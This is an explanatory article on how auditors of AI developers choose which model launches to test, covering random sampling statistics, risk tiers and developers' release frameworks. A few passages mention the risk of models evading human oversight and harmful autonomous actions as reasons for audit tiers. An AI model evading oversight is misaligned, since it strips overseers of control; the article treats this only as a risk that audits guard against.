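# Choosing which AI model launches to audit: random sampling, risk tiers and targeted selection

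## What a launch test checks, and three ways to choose launches

Launch selection is the step in an audit of an AI developer's safety controls where the auditor decides which model launches to examine. A large developer may launch dozens of models and updates a year. Its own rules require certain safety steps for each one, and an auditor checking whether staff carried them out may have time to examine fewer than half of the launches. A random sample lets the auditor estimate how often staff failed to carry out the steps over the whole year, but it can miss the few launches that carry most of the risk. If the auditor picks the riskiest launches instead, those are covered, but the results can't be used to estimate how often the steps failed in the others. Financial auditors have faced the same choice for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

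A launch is a model, a model update or a change of safeguards that the developer puts into use, publicly or inside the company. The definition includes internal use because models can do harm before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers.

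### Internal audit at AI developers

Internal auditors check whether an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work, and report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Some organisations employ their own internal auditors and others contract the work out. Gomez and colleagues trace the discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and the public sector.

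In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett made an early case for internal audit at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. He argued that dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone noticing, and that these companies did not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. Internal auditors could find practices that do not work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk. He also warned that audits slow things down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the whole benefit depends on whether the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice.

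Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors examine models, including whether dangerous-capability tests reflect real behaviour. Auditors would also examine the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring, and governance, meaning who decides on a release and with what information. They think the most flexible arrangement is for a chief audit executive inside the company to bring in outside specialists. They also tie the proposal to Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. By their account, a signatory must assign responsibility for assessing whether it manages systemic risk adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the signatory decides who does the assessment.

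Their method for choosing what to audit starts from a list of rated risks. The auditor traces how each risk could lead to harm, marks the controls along the way, and treats each control as a candidate for review. An illustrative plan gives 100 days in the first quarter to the company's tests for dangerous cyber capabilities and 80 days in the third to incident response. The method determines which controls to audit, but not which launches. An auditor with 100 days for capability tests still has to decide whether to review the tests of the year's largest model, a random dozen models, or every model. Gomez and colleagues offer no method for that decision and don't include it among their open questions, which concern sourcing, new types of control, automated auditing, and the division of labour between auditors, evaluators, safety teams and boards.

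Developers have since made similar commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should have an internal team that determines whether its controls operate as intended, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the reports of both. The internal team's task is most of an internal auditor's job, but the summary uses the word "independent" only for the external auditor and the committee. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form the team and hire the external auditor by the end of the month. An agreement to form a team by a certain date is weaker evidence than a working team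 that has a charter and reports to the board.

The accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, so it also leaves open which launches to audit. In AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" and said that model generations are now only weeks apart. If he is right about the pace, an auditor will have many launches to choose from each year.

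ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, outside evaluators who study models, training runs and safeguards. Their findings may well matter more for safety than any audit of paperwork, but even taken together, they do not establish whether the company followed its own release rules throughout a year.

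### Testing a single launch

A control is a step that the developer requires at each launch. Auditors distinguish its design (whether the step would deal with the risk if everyone followed it) from its operation (whether people followed it). Gomez and colleagues give the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where procedures existed on paper, but audits of daily practice found that staff systematically failed to follow them. From here on, "launch test" means a test of a control's operation.

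Suppose that an invented developer updates a mid-sized model on May 14. Its rules require four things of every launch:

- staff finish the dangerous-capability tests before release;
- the responsible body signs off;
- the safeguards are live at launch;
- the company publishes a safety report.

For the capability tests, the auditor compares the time of the final results with the time the model first became available. A team could keep training the model after the tests, so the auditor also checks that the version tested was the version released. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the two cryptographically. For the sign-off, the auditor reads the minutes to check that the right body approved this launch before May 14. The safety report is easy to check because the auditor can look up its publication date without the company's help.

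The safeguards are harder to check because they can change. If the auditor tests the model's filters in November, the result may not hold for May 14. To learn what was running on May 14, the auditor needs configuration records and logs from that day, or an archived copy of the set-up on which to repeat the developer's own checks.

An auditor needs more evidence than the launch team's word that everything went to plan. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US public companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, staff's answers alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. Under its standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, an auditor who cannot test a selected item, even by an alternative procedure, should ordinarily treat it as a failure of the control. If nobody can produce the minutes for May 14, the auditor would therefore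 ordinarily count the sign-off as a failure, even though the meeting may have taken place.

Both standards concern financial audits and do not bind an AI developer's internal auditors, so applying them to model launches is an analogy. The analogy is fairly close for controls like these four, which leave a dated record each time staff perform them. The PCAOB considers sampling generally unsuitable for controls that leave no documentary evidence.

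A launch is a deviation if a control did not operate as prescribed, regardless of how serious the failure was. Capability tests that finished an hour after release count as one deviation, and so do capability tests that nobody ran. A weak test that finished on schedule is not a deviation, so an auditor has to assess the tests' design and quality separately.

### From one launch to a year of them

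The developer in this invented example made 60 launches in the year. Four were in the frontier tier, which is the highest risk, 16 were in the middle tier and 40 were minor. The auditor set the criteria for the tiers before selecting any launches, and has time to test 25.

The 60 launches are the population, the full list the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. The auditor cannot select a launch that is missing from the list.

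The deviation rate is the share of launches in a stated group that are deviations, and it depends heavily on which control and which group the auditor states. Suppose that, unknown to the auditor, two of the 60 launches lacked a sign-off and five lacked a published safety report, with one launch lacking both. The deviation rate is then 3.3% for sign-off and 8.3% for the report. If the two are treated as a single control, the rate is 10%, because six launches failed at least one of them. The PCAOB asks for this combined count when several controls are needed together to affect the risk. If one of the two launches without a sign-off was a frontier launch, the deviation rate for sign-off is still 3.3% across the year, but it is 25% among the four frontier launches.

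### Three means of selection

AS 1105 (paragraphs .22 to .28) gives an auditor three ways to choose what to test: selecting all items, selecting specific items, and audit sampling. The auditor may combine them.

*Selecting all items* means testing the entire population or an entire stratum of it, which for launches is a risk tier. The PCAOB says this might suit a population made up of a few large items, a significant risk that the other means of selection do not adequately address, or a test that a computer can run on every item. The four frontier launches resemble the few large items. The publication check fits the last example, since a short script could compare report dates with release dates for all 60 launches. The auditor would then need the 25 places only for controls that take more work to test.

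*Selecting specific items* means picking launches because of something the auditor knows about them. The PCAOB mentions items that are suspicious, unusual or particularly prone to risk, and items with a history of error. A release that went out two days after testing began would qualify, and so would any launch by a team that failed last year's audit. A financial auditor can also select every item above a certain amount, to cover a large share of the money in an account. Similarly, an auditor of launches could test every launch above some level of training compute, but couldn't say that those launches make up 80 or 90 percent of the risk, because there is no agreed total.

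The PCAOB does not allow an auditor who tests specific items to project the results to the whole population. Say the auditor hand-picks 25 of the year's 60 launches and finds five without a proper sign-off. The auditor has not looked at the other 35 launches, so based on these tests alone, the year's total could be anything from five to 40. The results don't justify applying the 20% rate to all 60 launches and inferring 12 deviations. That estimate could be too high or too low. Hand-picked launches may fail more often than the rest because the auditor chose them for their warning signs, or less often because staff take the most care over launches they know to be dangerous.

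*Audit sampling* means testing some items to learn about all of them, so an auditor who opens three launch files only to see how the company works has not taken a sample and should not report the result as one. Under AS 2315, the auditor should select a sample that can be expected to represent the population, which requires that every item have a chance of being selected. The deviation rate in the sample is then the best estimate of the rate in the population. If the 25 launches had been drawn at random, five deviations would suggest about 12 in the year, with a margin of error the auditor can calculate.

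### Nonstatistical sampling and judgmental selection

People often confuse nonstatistical sampling with judgmental selection, probably because both seem to rest on the auditor's judgment. The PCAOB accepts both statistical and nonstatistical sampling, and requires professional judgment in each. Nonstatistical samplers don't use statistical theory to quantify sampling risk, the chance that the sample leads to a different conclusion from testing everything. They still aim for a representative sample, and the PCAOB expects a properly applied nonstatistical sample to ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

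Two auditors could each choose 25 of the 60 launches without using statistics. The first goes down the list and marks 25 with no reason for preferring any of them. Auditors call this haphazard selection, and the PCAOB names it as a way to obtain a representative sample in its paragraphs on account balances. For controls, it mentions only random-based selection, as one way to do so. The first auditor can offer an estimate for the year, but without a calculated margin of error, and unconscious habits, such as skipping the launches with the thickest files, may bias the selection. The second auditor reads the release notes and marks the 25 launches that look most worrying, which is a judgmental selection. An unremarkable minor update has no chance of being chosen, so the rule against projection applies in full.

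Calling 25 hand-picked launches a "nonstatistical sample" in an audit report would therefore be a mistake, because the label would suggest to a board that the result applies to all 60 launches.

Random sampling has its own problem at this scale. In the PCAOB's illustration for controls, an auditor who tests 60 items and finds no deviations may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk that the true deviation rate is above 5 percent. The hypothetical developer made only 60 launches, so a sample of that size would include all of them.

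## What a random sample proves, and where it fails for unequal launches

Auditors usually use attribute sampling to test a control on part of a population. They check randomly chosen items for a yes-or-no property, here whether a launch is a deviation, and use the count to estimate the deviation rate in the population. The sample also gives an upper limit, the highest rate still compatible with it at a stated confidence. An auditor deciding whether to rely on a control should look mostly at the upper limit, because a sample can contain no deviations by luck even if staff often skip the required step.

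The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes a guide to the method. An early edition, *Audit sampling* (1983), explains it step by step, and the PCAOB asks for much the same in paragraphs .31 to .41 of AS 2315.

### Setting up the test

The auditor starts by writing down what will count as a deviation. The AICPA bases this definition on the procedure the company prescribed. If the company requires staff to stamp every paid invoice, a paid invoice without a stamp is a deviation, but "lack of effective cancellation" is not a usable definition because no rule mentions it. For launches, a usable definition would be "no minutes showing approval before the release date" rather than "poor oversight of the release".

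The guide also lets the auditor require less than the company does. If a purchase order requires four approvals and the auditor thinks one is enough, the auditor need not count the absence of the other three as a deviation. That makes sense for a financial auditor, who cares about the approvals only because they protect the accounts. An auditor who tells a board whether staff followed the safety rules has much less freedom to do this, because the board would take "no deviations" to mean that staff followed the rules as written.

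Next, the auditor needs a list of launches to sample from. The AICPA gives the example of a company that should bill every shipment. An auditor who samples the bills will never find an unbilled shipment, so the sample has to come from the shipping records. Similarly, sampling from a folder of published safety reports would miss any launch that had no report. Deployment logs are a better source, because a model should appear in them whether or not anyone wrote a report.

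The tolerable rate is the highest deviation rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests 5 percent or less for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it, and 10 percent or more for one who plans to rely on it less or has other evidence. The AICPA gives illustrative ranges of 2 to 7 percent for substantial reliance, 6 to 12 percent for moderate reliance and 11 to 20 percent for little. Out of 60 launches, 5 percent is three and 10 percent is six. A board that accepts a 5 percent rate may react differently when told it means three releases that nobody approved.

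The PCAOB reasons that auditors can tolerate some deviations because a deviation raises the risk of an error but doesn't always produce one. A payment with no approval on file may still be proper, and a model released without a sign-off may likewise be harmless. The argument is weaker where a single failure could be very harmful, so an auditor might accept three unapproved releases among minor updates but none among frontier models.

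The auditor also chooses how much sampling risk to accept, in particular the risk that the sample makes the control look better than it is. A PCAOB footnote mentions 5 to 10 percent as a level an auditor might have in mind, which corresponds to 90 to 95 percent confidence.

The simplest way to draw the sample for the developer with 60 launches is to number them and have a computer pick 25 different numbers. Every launch then has a 25 in 60 chance of selection, and every possible set of 25 is equally likely. Taking items at a fixed interval from a random starting point often works too, but the AICPA warns about patterns in the list. If a payroll lists construction crews of ten with the leader always in the same position, taking every tenth name selects either all the leaders or none of them. Similarly, if a developer follows each new model with an update to its safeguards, an auditor who takes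 every second launch would select only new models or only updates.

If the developer cancelled a selected launch before anyone used it, or if the control didn't apply to it, the auditor confirms this and replaces it using the next random number. A launch with missing records stays in the sample and normally counts as a deviation.

### A clean sample from a long list

Suppose a very long list has a deviation rate of *p*. One randomly chosen item is free of deviations with probability 1 − *p*. Removing a few items hardly changes a long list, so the probability that *n* randomly chosen items are all free of deviations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

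In the PCAOB's example, the auditor finds no deviations in a sample of 60 items, and the tolerable rate is 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the probability of a clean sample would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditor can therefore rule out rates above 5% with slightly more than 95% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is 4.9%. A clean sample of 59 items would also be enough to rule out rates above 5% at that confidence level, but 58 would fall just short.

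The PCAOB adds that with two or more deviations in the 60, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high, but it doesn't address the case of one deviation. In the AICPA's tables, the upper limit is 7.7% for one deviation and 10.2% for two, so even one is too many for a tolerable rate of 5% at this confidence level. One deviation in 60 is a rate of only 1.7%, but a population with a true rate of 5% produces one deviation or none in about 19% of samples of this size.

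An auditor who expects a few deviations can plan for them with a larger sample, but the required size rises quickly. For a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk, the AICPA's sample size is 59 if the auditor expects no deviations, 93 at an expected rate of 1%, 181 at 2% and 361 at 3%.

### The same test on 60 launches

The long-list formula gives an upper limit of 11.3% for 25 clean items. That is too pessimistic for a list of 60, because the auditor has already cleared 25 of the 60 and only the other 35 are in doubt. The right calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a short list without putting anything back. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals* gives the general formula. For a clean sample, it reduces to

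C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of launches, D the number of deviations among them, n the sample size, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a.

There is an easier way to see it. Imagine placing the deviations on the list one at a time. The probability that the first falls among the 35 untested launches is 35/60. Given that it does, the probability for the second is 34/59, then 33/58 for the third, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability that the sample misses every deviation:

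- with four deviations among the 60 launches, 10.7%;
- with five, 5.9%;
- with six, 3.2%.

If six launches had deviations, the sample would come up clean less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out six or more at 95% confidence. The auditor can't rule out five, which makes the upper limit 5 launches, or 8.3%. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (2021) also tests each possible total and keeps those consistent with the sample, but its intervals have a lower limit too, which is less useful to an auditor.

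If the sample contains deviations, the best estimate of the year's total is the share of sampled launches with deviations multiplied by the number of launches that year, as in *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024). One deviation in a sample of 25 gives an estimate of 2.4 among 60 launches. The table gives the estimates and upper limits, with the AICPA's figures for long lists in the last column.

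| Deviations among the 25 tested | Best estimate for all 60 | Upper limit for all 60, at 95% confidence | Upper limit for a very long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 launches (8.3%) | 11.3% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 8 launches (13.3%) | 17.6% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 11 launches (18.3%) | over 20% |

If 25 tests find no deviations, the sample supports a tolerable rate of 10% but not 5%. To show that no more than three of the 60 launches were deviations, the auditor would need to test 31 launches and find no deviations for 95% confidence, or 26 for 90%. The required sample shrinks much more slowly than the population. In the AICPA's illustration, with a tolerable rate of 5% and an expected rate of 1%, a population of 100,000 requires 93 tests and a population of 50 still requires 45.

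A sample this small can also easily fail a good control. At a tolerable rate of 10%, a single deviation in the sample fails the control, because it raises the upper limit to 13.3%. If two of the 60 launches were deviations, the true rate would be 3.3%, well within what the auditor would accept, but the sample would have a 66% chance of including at least one of them. The PCAOB treats this kind of error as a matter of efficiency, since a financial auditor who can't rely on a control can do more testing of the accounts themselves. An auditor of launches has no accounts to test, so a false alarm causes more trouble.

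Here, "95% confidence" means that if there had been six or more deviations in the year, at most 3.2% of the possible draws would have come out clean. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that there were five or fewer. Auditors often use this looser reading. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes confidence levels as the probability with which an auditor can conclude that a balance is not materially misstated. To get a probability of that kind, the auditor would have to state, before the test, how likely each number of deviations was, and the calculation above includes no such assumption.

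The upper limit also covers only sampling risk. If an auditor reads 25 sets of minutes and misses a backdated approval, the reported limit of five launches will be wrong. The AICPA says that no sampling method can measure this nonsampling risk, but that good planning and supervision can reduce it.

### How audit firms sample controls

*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six large audit firms, including the Big Four, and found them evenly split between statistical and nonstatistical sampling of controls. The five firms that gave figures for their inputs typically planned for no deviations and set tolerable deviation rates of 5 to 10 percent. Most used 90 or 95 percent confidence, though one went as low as 60 percent for some work. Without that low figure, the inputs imply samples of 22 to 59 items. The 25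 launches in the invented example would be near the bottom of that range.

The FRC's 2023 review covered seven large UK firms. For a control that staff perform many times a day, firms that planned for no deviations tested samples of 10 to 60 items, though they used both extremes only occasionally. Two firms let their teams plan for one deviation, which raises the sample from 25 to 40. Six of the seven firms based their sample sizes at least partly on the AICPA's guide, and the seventh used no statistical model.

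A control that staff perform 60 times a year is closer to a weekly control than to one they perform many times a day, and the firms' minimum samples for weekly controls were only 4 to 11 items. If an auditor samples 11 of 60 launches and finds no deviations, there could still be as many as 13 in the year at 95% confidence. With a clean sample of four, there could be as many as 30, half the total. Financial auditors can defend such small samples because they combine them with other evidence about the same accounts. Without such evidence, an auditor of launches who used the weekly sample sizes would have almost no basis for a statement about the year.

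Five of the six firms in the American survey allowed haphazard selection, and Christensen and colleagues report that only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. Practice also differs from policy. In several inspections, the FRC found that the team's sample calculator recorded "random" selection when the team had chosen items haphazardly. Both reviews help show what large firms consider normal, but neither gives much reason to think that the normal sample is the right size for a list of launches.

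### Why unequal launches are a problem

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the deviation rate even when some launches are far more dangerous than others. Each launch has the same 25 in 60 chance of selection, so each deviation does too, whichever tier it belongs to. Over many draws, the average rate in the sample equals the rate in the population. The problems are what the rate measures and how few frontier launches the sample contains.

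In attribute sampling, as the AICPA explains, every deviation has equal weight regardless of the amount of money involved. Suppose the developer made 60 launches in each of two years and missed two sign-offs each year. The missed sign-offs were for minor updates in the first year and for frontier models in the second, when half of the most dangerous launches went out without approval. The deviation rate is 3.3% in both years. A larger sample would not reveal the difference, because the rate would still be 3.3% if the auditor tested all 60 launches.

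An auditor who found a missing sign-off on a frontier model would surely look beyond the percentage, and the PCAOB requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number. But this helps only with deviations in the sample. In the second year, a random sample of 25 has a 34% chance of missing both frontier failures, the same as its chance of missing both minor failures in the first year. If the sample missed both failures in each year, the auditor would conclude both times that there were no deviations in the 25 launches sampled and at most five in all 60.

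On average, the sample contains 1.7 of the four frontier launches. The table shows how the draws divide up.

| Frontier launches among the 25 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| One | 33.6% |
| Two | 36.6% |
| Three | 16.5% |
| All four | 2.6% |

In about one draw in nine, then, the auditor tests no frontier launch. If that sample is clean, the upper limit is still five deviations, and all four frontier launches could be among them. A clean sample that included all four would give the same upper limit. The board can't tell from the limit which of these happened, so the auditor would have to report separately how many frontier launches the sample included.

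The auditor also can't get a useful result for the frontier tier from the one or two of its launches in the sample. Suppose the sample includes two of the tier's four launches and both pass. If the other two were deviations, the auditor would still have had a one in six chance of picking the two good ones, so a deviation rate of 50% in the tier can't be excluded. Even if three are tested and pass, the fourth could be a deviation, and the chance of missing it would be 25%. In a tier this small, when every tested launch passes, the upper limit on the number of deviations at 95% confidence is always the number of untested launches.

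Random sampling can detect frontier failures when there are several of them. If all four frontier launches were deviations, a sample of 25 would catch at least one of them 89% of the time, and one is enough to raise the alarm. The sample is much less reliable for isolated failures. It misses a single deviation 58% of the time, even though a single bad launch at a frontier developer may be the one that matters.

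The same control may also work differently from tier to tier. According to the AICPA, auditors expect staff to apply a control in the same way to every transaction, whatever its size, which is why it advises against testing only the large ones. That expectation may be false for launches. Sign-off for a frontier model could mean that a committee spends an afternoon reviewing the test results, while sign-off for a minor update could mean that a team lead ticks a box. If so, the overall rate averages two very different processes.

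The deviation rate also counts every launch equally, though the 40 minor launches make up two thirds of the list and the four frontier launches one fifteenth. If staff skipped the sign-off on every frontier model and never on anything else, the rate would be 6.7%. Two of the firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues use 10% as their standard tolerable rate. By that standard, an auditor could rely on a control that failed for every frontier launch, where it mattered most.

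When a company replaces one control with another during the year, the AICPA says the auditor can take a single sample across the whole year or a separate sample for each control, depending on what the auditor wants to rely on. By the same logic, one sample across all tiers supports a conclusion about the year's launches in general, but a board that wants to know whether the committee did its job on frontier models needs separate tests of that tier.

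Financial auditors can avoid weighting all items equally when they want a conclusion in dollars. The AICPA describes a method in which an item's chance of selection rises with its recorded amount. This method can't be applied to launches because there is no agreed figure for the risk of each one.

### The case for random selection

Random selection guards against the auditor's own bias and other people's influence. The FRC warns that haphazard selection carries a greater risk of bias, and wants firms to encourage random selection wherever it is feasible. All seven firms agreed to consider changing their guidance. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors may struggle to pick unbiased samples by hand, and point out that a spreadsheet can do it easily. A random draw also prevents a launch team from steering the auditor towards its tidiest files. If the auditor records the program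 and its starting value, a second person can repeat the draw and check that nobody replaced an awkward launch.

Staff will also find a random draw hard to predict. If any launch may be tested, they have a reason to follow the rules on all of them, whereas teams launching smaller models could relax if they knew that only the largest were tested. This advantage can be lost if the sample is drawn early. The AICPA describes auditors who pick document numbers before the year is over, including numbers not yet used, so that testing can begin early. An auditor of launches could do the same, but would have to keep the numbers secret. If staff learned that the 43rd launch of the year was on the list, they would take special care over it, and the sample would make the control look better than it was.

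Perhaps the greatest advantage of random sampling is that the auditor doesn't need to know which launches are dangerous. The PCAOB considers sampling especially useful where the auditor has no special knowledge about the items, and with AI models even the developer may know little. Suppose the developer files an update as minor, but it has a dangerous capability nobody tested for. In a simple random sample of 25 from 60 launches, that update has the same 42% chance of being picked as the year's largest model. The upper limit of five deviations also holds however badly the developer has sorted its launches. An auditor who uses risk tiers to decide what to test loses some of this protection, because a dangerous update in the wrong tier may get less scrutiny than it would under random sampling.

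## Sorting launches into risk tiers

Someone has to decide which launches count as frontier before an auditor can give them more attention than the rest. Developers usually have their own risk ratings, because some of their safety steps apply only to dangerous models. The auditor can start from those ratings but should check them first, because people who want to release a model soon have a reason to rate it low. Developers also design the ratings to decide what safeguards a model needs, not how an auditor should allocate 25 tests.

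### A procedure for assigning tiers

1. Choose the criteria. For each tier, write down the facts that put a launch there, in terms that another person could check against the records.
2. Fix the criteria, with a date, before selecting any launches or opening any test files.
3. Assign every launch on the list to a tier and note which criterion decided it.
4. Ask someone outside the release team, who doesn't report to its managers, to check the assignments.
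5. Record every later change, with the old tier, the new tier, the date and the reason.

The tier criteria have to be set before the launches are checked, because moving a single launch can change the result. Suppose one of the invented developer's four frontier launches had no sign-off, giving that tier a deviation rate of 25%. If the auditor sees this and then decides that the launch belonged in the middle tier, the frontier tier has no deviations in three launches and the middle tier has one in 17, or 5.9%, even though staff did nothing differently.

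Some changes of tier are legitimate, because evidence about a model keeps arriving. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model did meet that level. An auditor's record of a tier change should likewise include two dated judgments and the evidence that came between them. The record may also be useful where the law attaches duties to a substantially modified model.

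A tier change after release is harder to handle. Suppose a launch is released as a minor update with a team lead's approval, and six weeks later the developer decides it was a frontier launch that the release committee should have seen. If the evidence for the higher tier was available on the release date, the auditor should record the original tier assignment as a deviation, even though the team followed the sign-off rule for minor updates. Otherwise the file would show no deviation, and nobody would learn that the committee had never seen the model. If the evidence appeared only later, nobody broke a rule, and the auditor only moves the launch to the frontier tier.

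### Choosing the criteria

Developers rely most on measured capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

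Thresholds like these identify the highest-risk launches but don't help much in sorting the rest. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI dropped the earlier "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them when applying the framework. If only the four frontier launches in the invented example reached High, the other 56 would all fall into one group.

A capability rating also depends on the quality of the tests behind it. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy change log that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, although it thought they were unlikely to have underestimated capabilities by much. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that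 ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The auditor therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, describes a sensible one. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. An auditor can likewise move doubtful launches up a tier, though this means running a few unnecessary tests.

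Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easier to verify. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. OpenAI's governance framework depends on such legal thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not. Compute has become a weaker guide to capability because, as OpenAI explains, advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. It is also unclear how auditors should count compute for updates. Counting all the compute behind the underlying model would put every small fix to a large model in the top tier, while counting only the compute added by the update would put almost no updates there.

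Capability thresholds don't account for reach, the number of people who use a model. Reach matters for harms that are mild for one person but serious across a hundred million. An auditor working after the end of the year can use actual user numbers to decide what to test, but it would be unfair to fault the release team for failing to predict them.

Tool access can change the risk even when the underlying model stays the same. A model that could only answer questions becomes more dangerous when it can run code, send emails or control a browser. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so the rating depends on what the developer connects the model to.

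Assigning tiers to launches rather than models lets an auditor account for differences in safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with different safeguards, so the auditor can put the version with looser safeguards in a higher tier. New safeguards also deserve attention, even when the developer means them to be stricter, because a filter that replaces an older one may fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

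The last criterion is internal use before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. They recommend a risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The date internal use starts matters for the launch test as well as the tier. If staff begin using a model on March 1, finish its dangerous-capability tests on April 5 and release it on April 12, they finished testing a week before the public release but five weeks after internal use began.

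For the invented developer, the auditor might settle on these rules:

- A launch is *frontier* if the developer found that the model had reached one of its top capability thresholds, or couldn't rule it out; if the model was markedly more capable than anything the company already had in use; or if the launch loosened the safeguards on such a model.
- A launch is *middle* if it gave a model new tools, let outsiders fine-tune it or download its weights, replaced a safeguard, changed a model already in the frontier tier, or reached more than 10 million users.
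- Every other launch is *minor*.

"Markedly more capable" needs a numerical threshold, such as a fixed margin on a fixed set of benchmarks, or two people will read it differently. A launch that qualifies for more than one tier goes in the highest. Scoring each criterion from one to five and adding up the scores instead could let a low score for compute cancel out a missing safeguard.

Suppose the May 14 update did not change the mid-sized model's test scores but allowed the model to run code on users' computers. This would be a minor launch by capability and compute, but the new tool access would put it in the middle tier.

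### How existing frameworks sort the same launch

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. The examples it gives are:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally;
- any agentic system, including an important one for internal use only, that substantially advances the capability frontier;
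- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, that makes the old reports no longer reasonably applicable;
- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

According to a footnote, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has already judged to be below High, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This default is reasonable for most small updates, but it is the opposite of OpenAI's habit of rating frontier models upwards when in doubt, because somebody has to notice a derived model's gain in capability first.

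OpenAI's governance framework covers models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU. It sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. For cyber and biological risks, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of the High and Critical levels. The framework's processes apply to external deployments and, in some cases, to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk.

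Anthropic's policy bases some reporting requirements on comparisons between models. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models. The report covers internal models only if Anthropic decides that they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Between reports, according to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the risk has changed if a model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report.

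The table applies the three sets of rules to the same launches.

| Launch | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model distilled from one below High, released to everyone | Ordinarily no new measures | In scope only if it meets a legal definition | Next Risk Report, with no separate discussion unless significantly more capable |
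| An existing public model that gains new tools | Covered if the old reports no longer fit | New report if the integration raises the risk | Next Risk Report, with no separate discussion unless significantly more capable |
| A more capable model that only staff use | Covered if it is agentic and substantially advances the frontier | Covered in some cases, for risks of evading oversight | Covered if Anthropic judges the added risk significant |

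The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a rule for small launches. It allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full risk assessment. Roughly, the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and it must have no known difference that would raise the risk. The distilled model in the table might well qualify, but the model with new tools might not, even with identical scores, because tools can create new risk scenarios.

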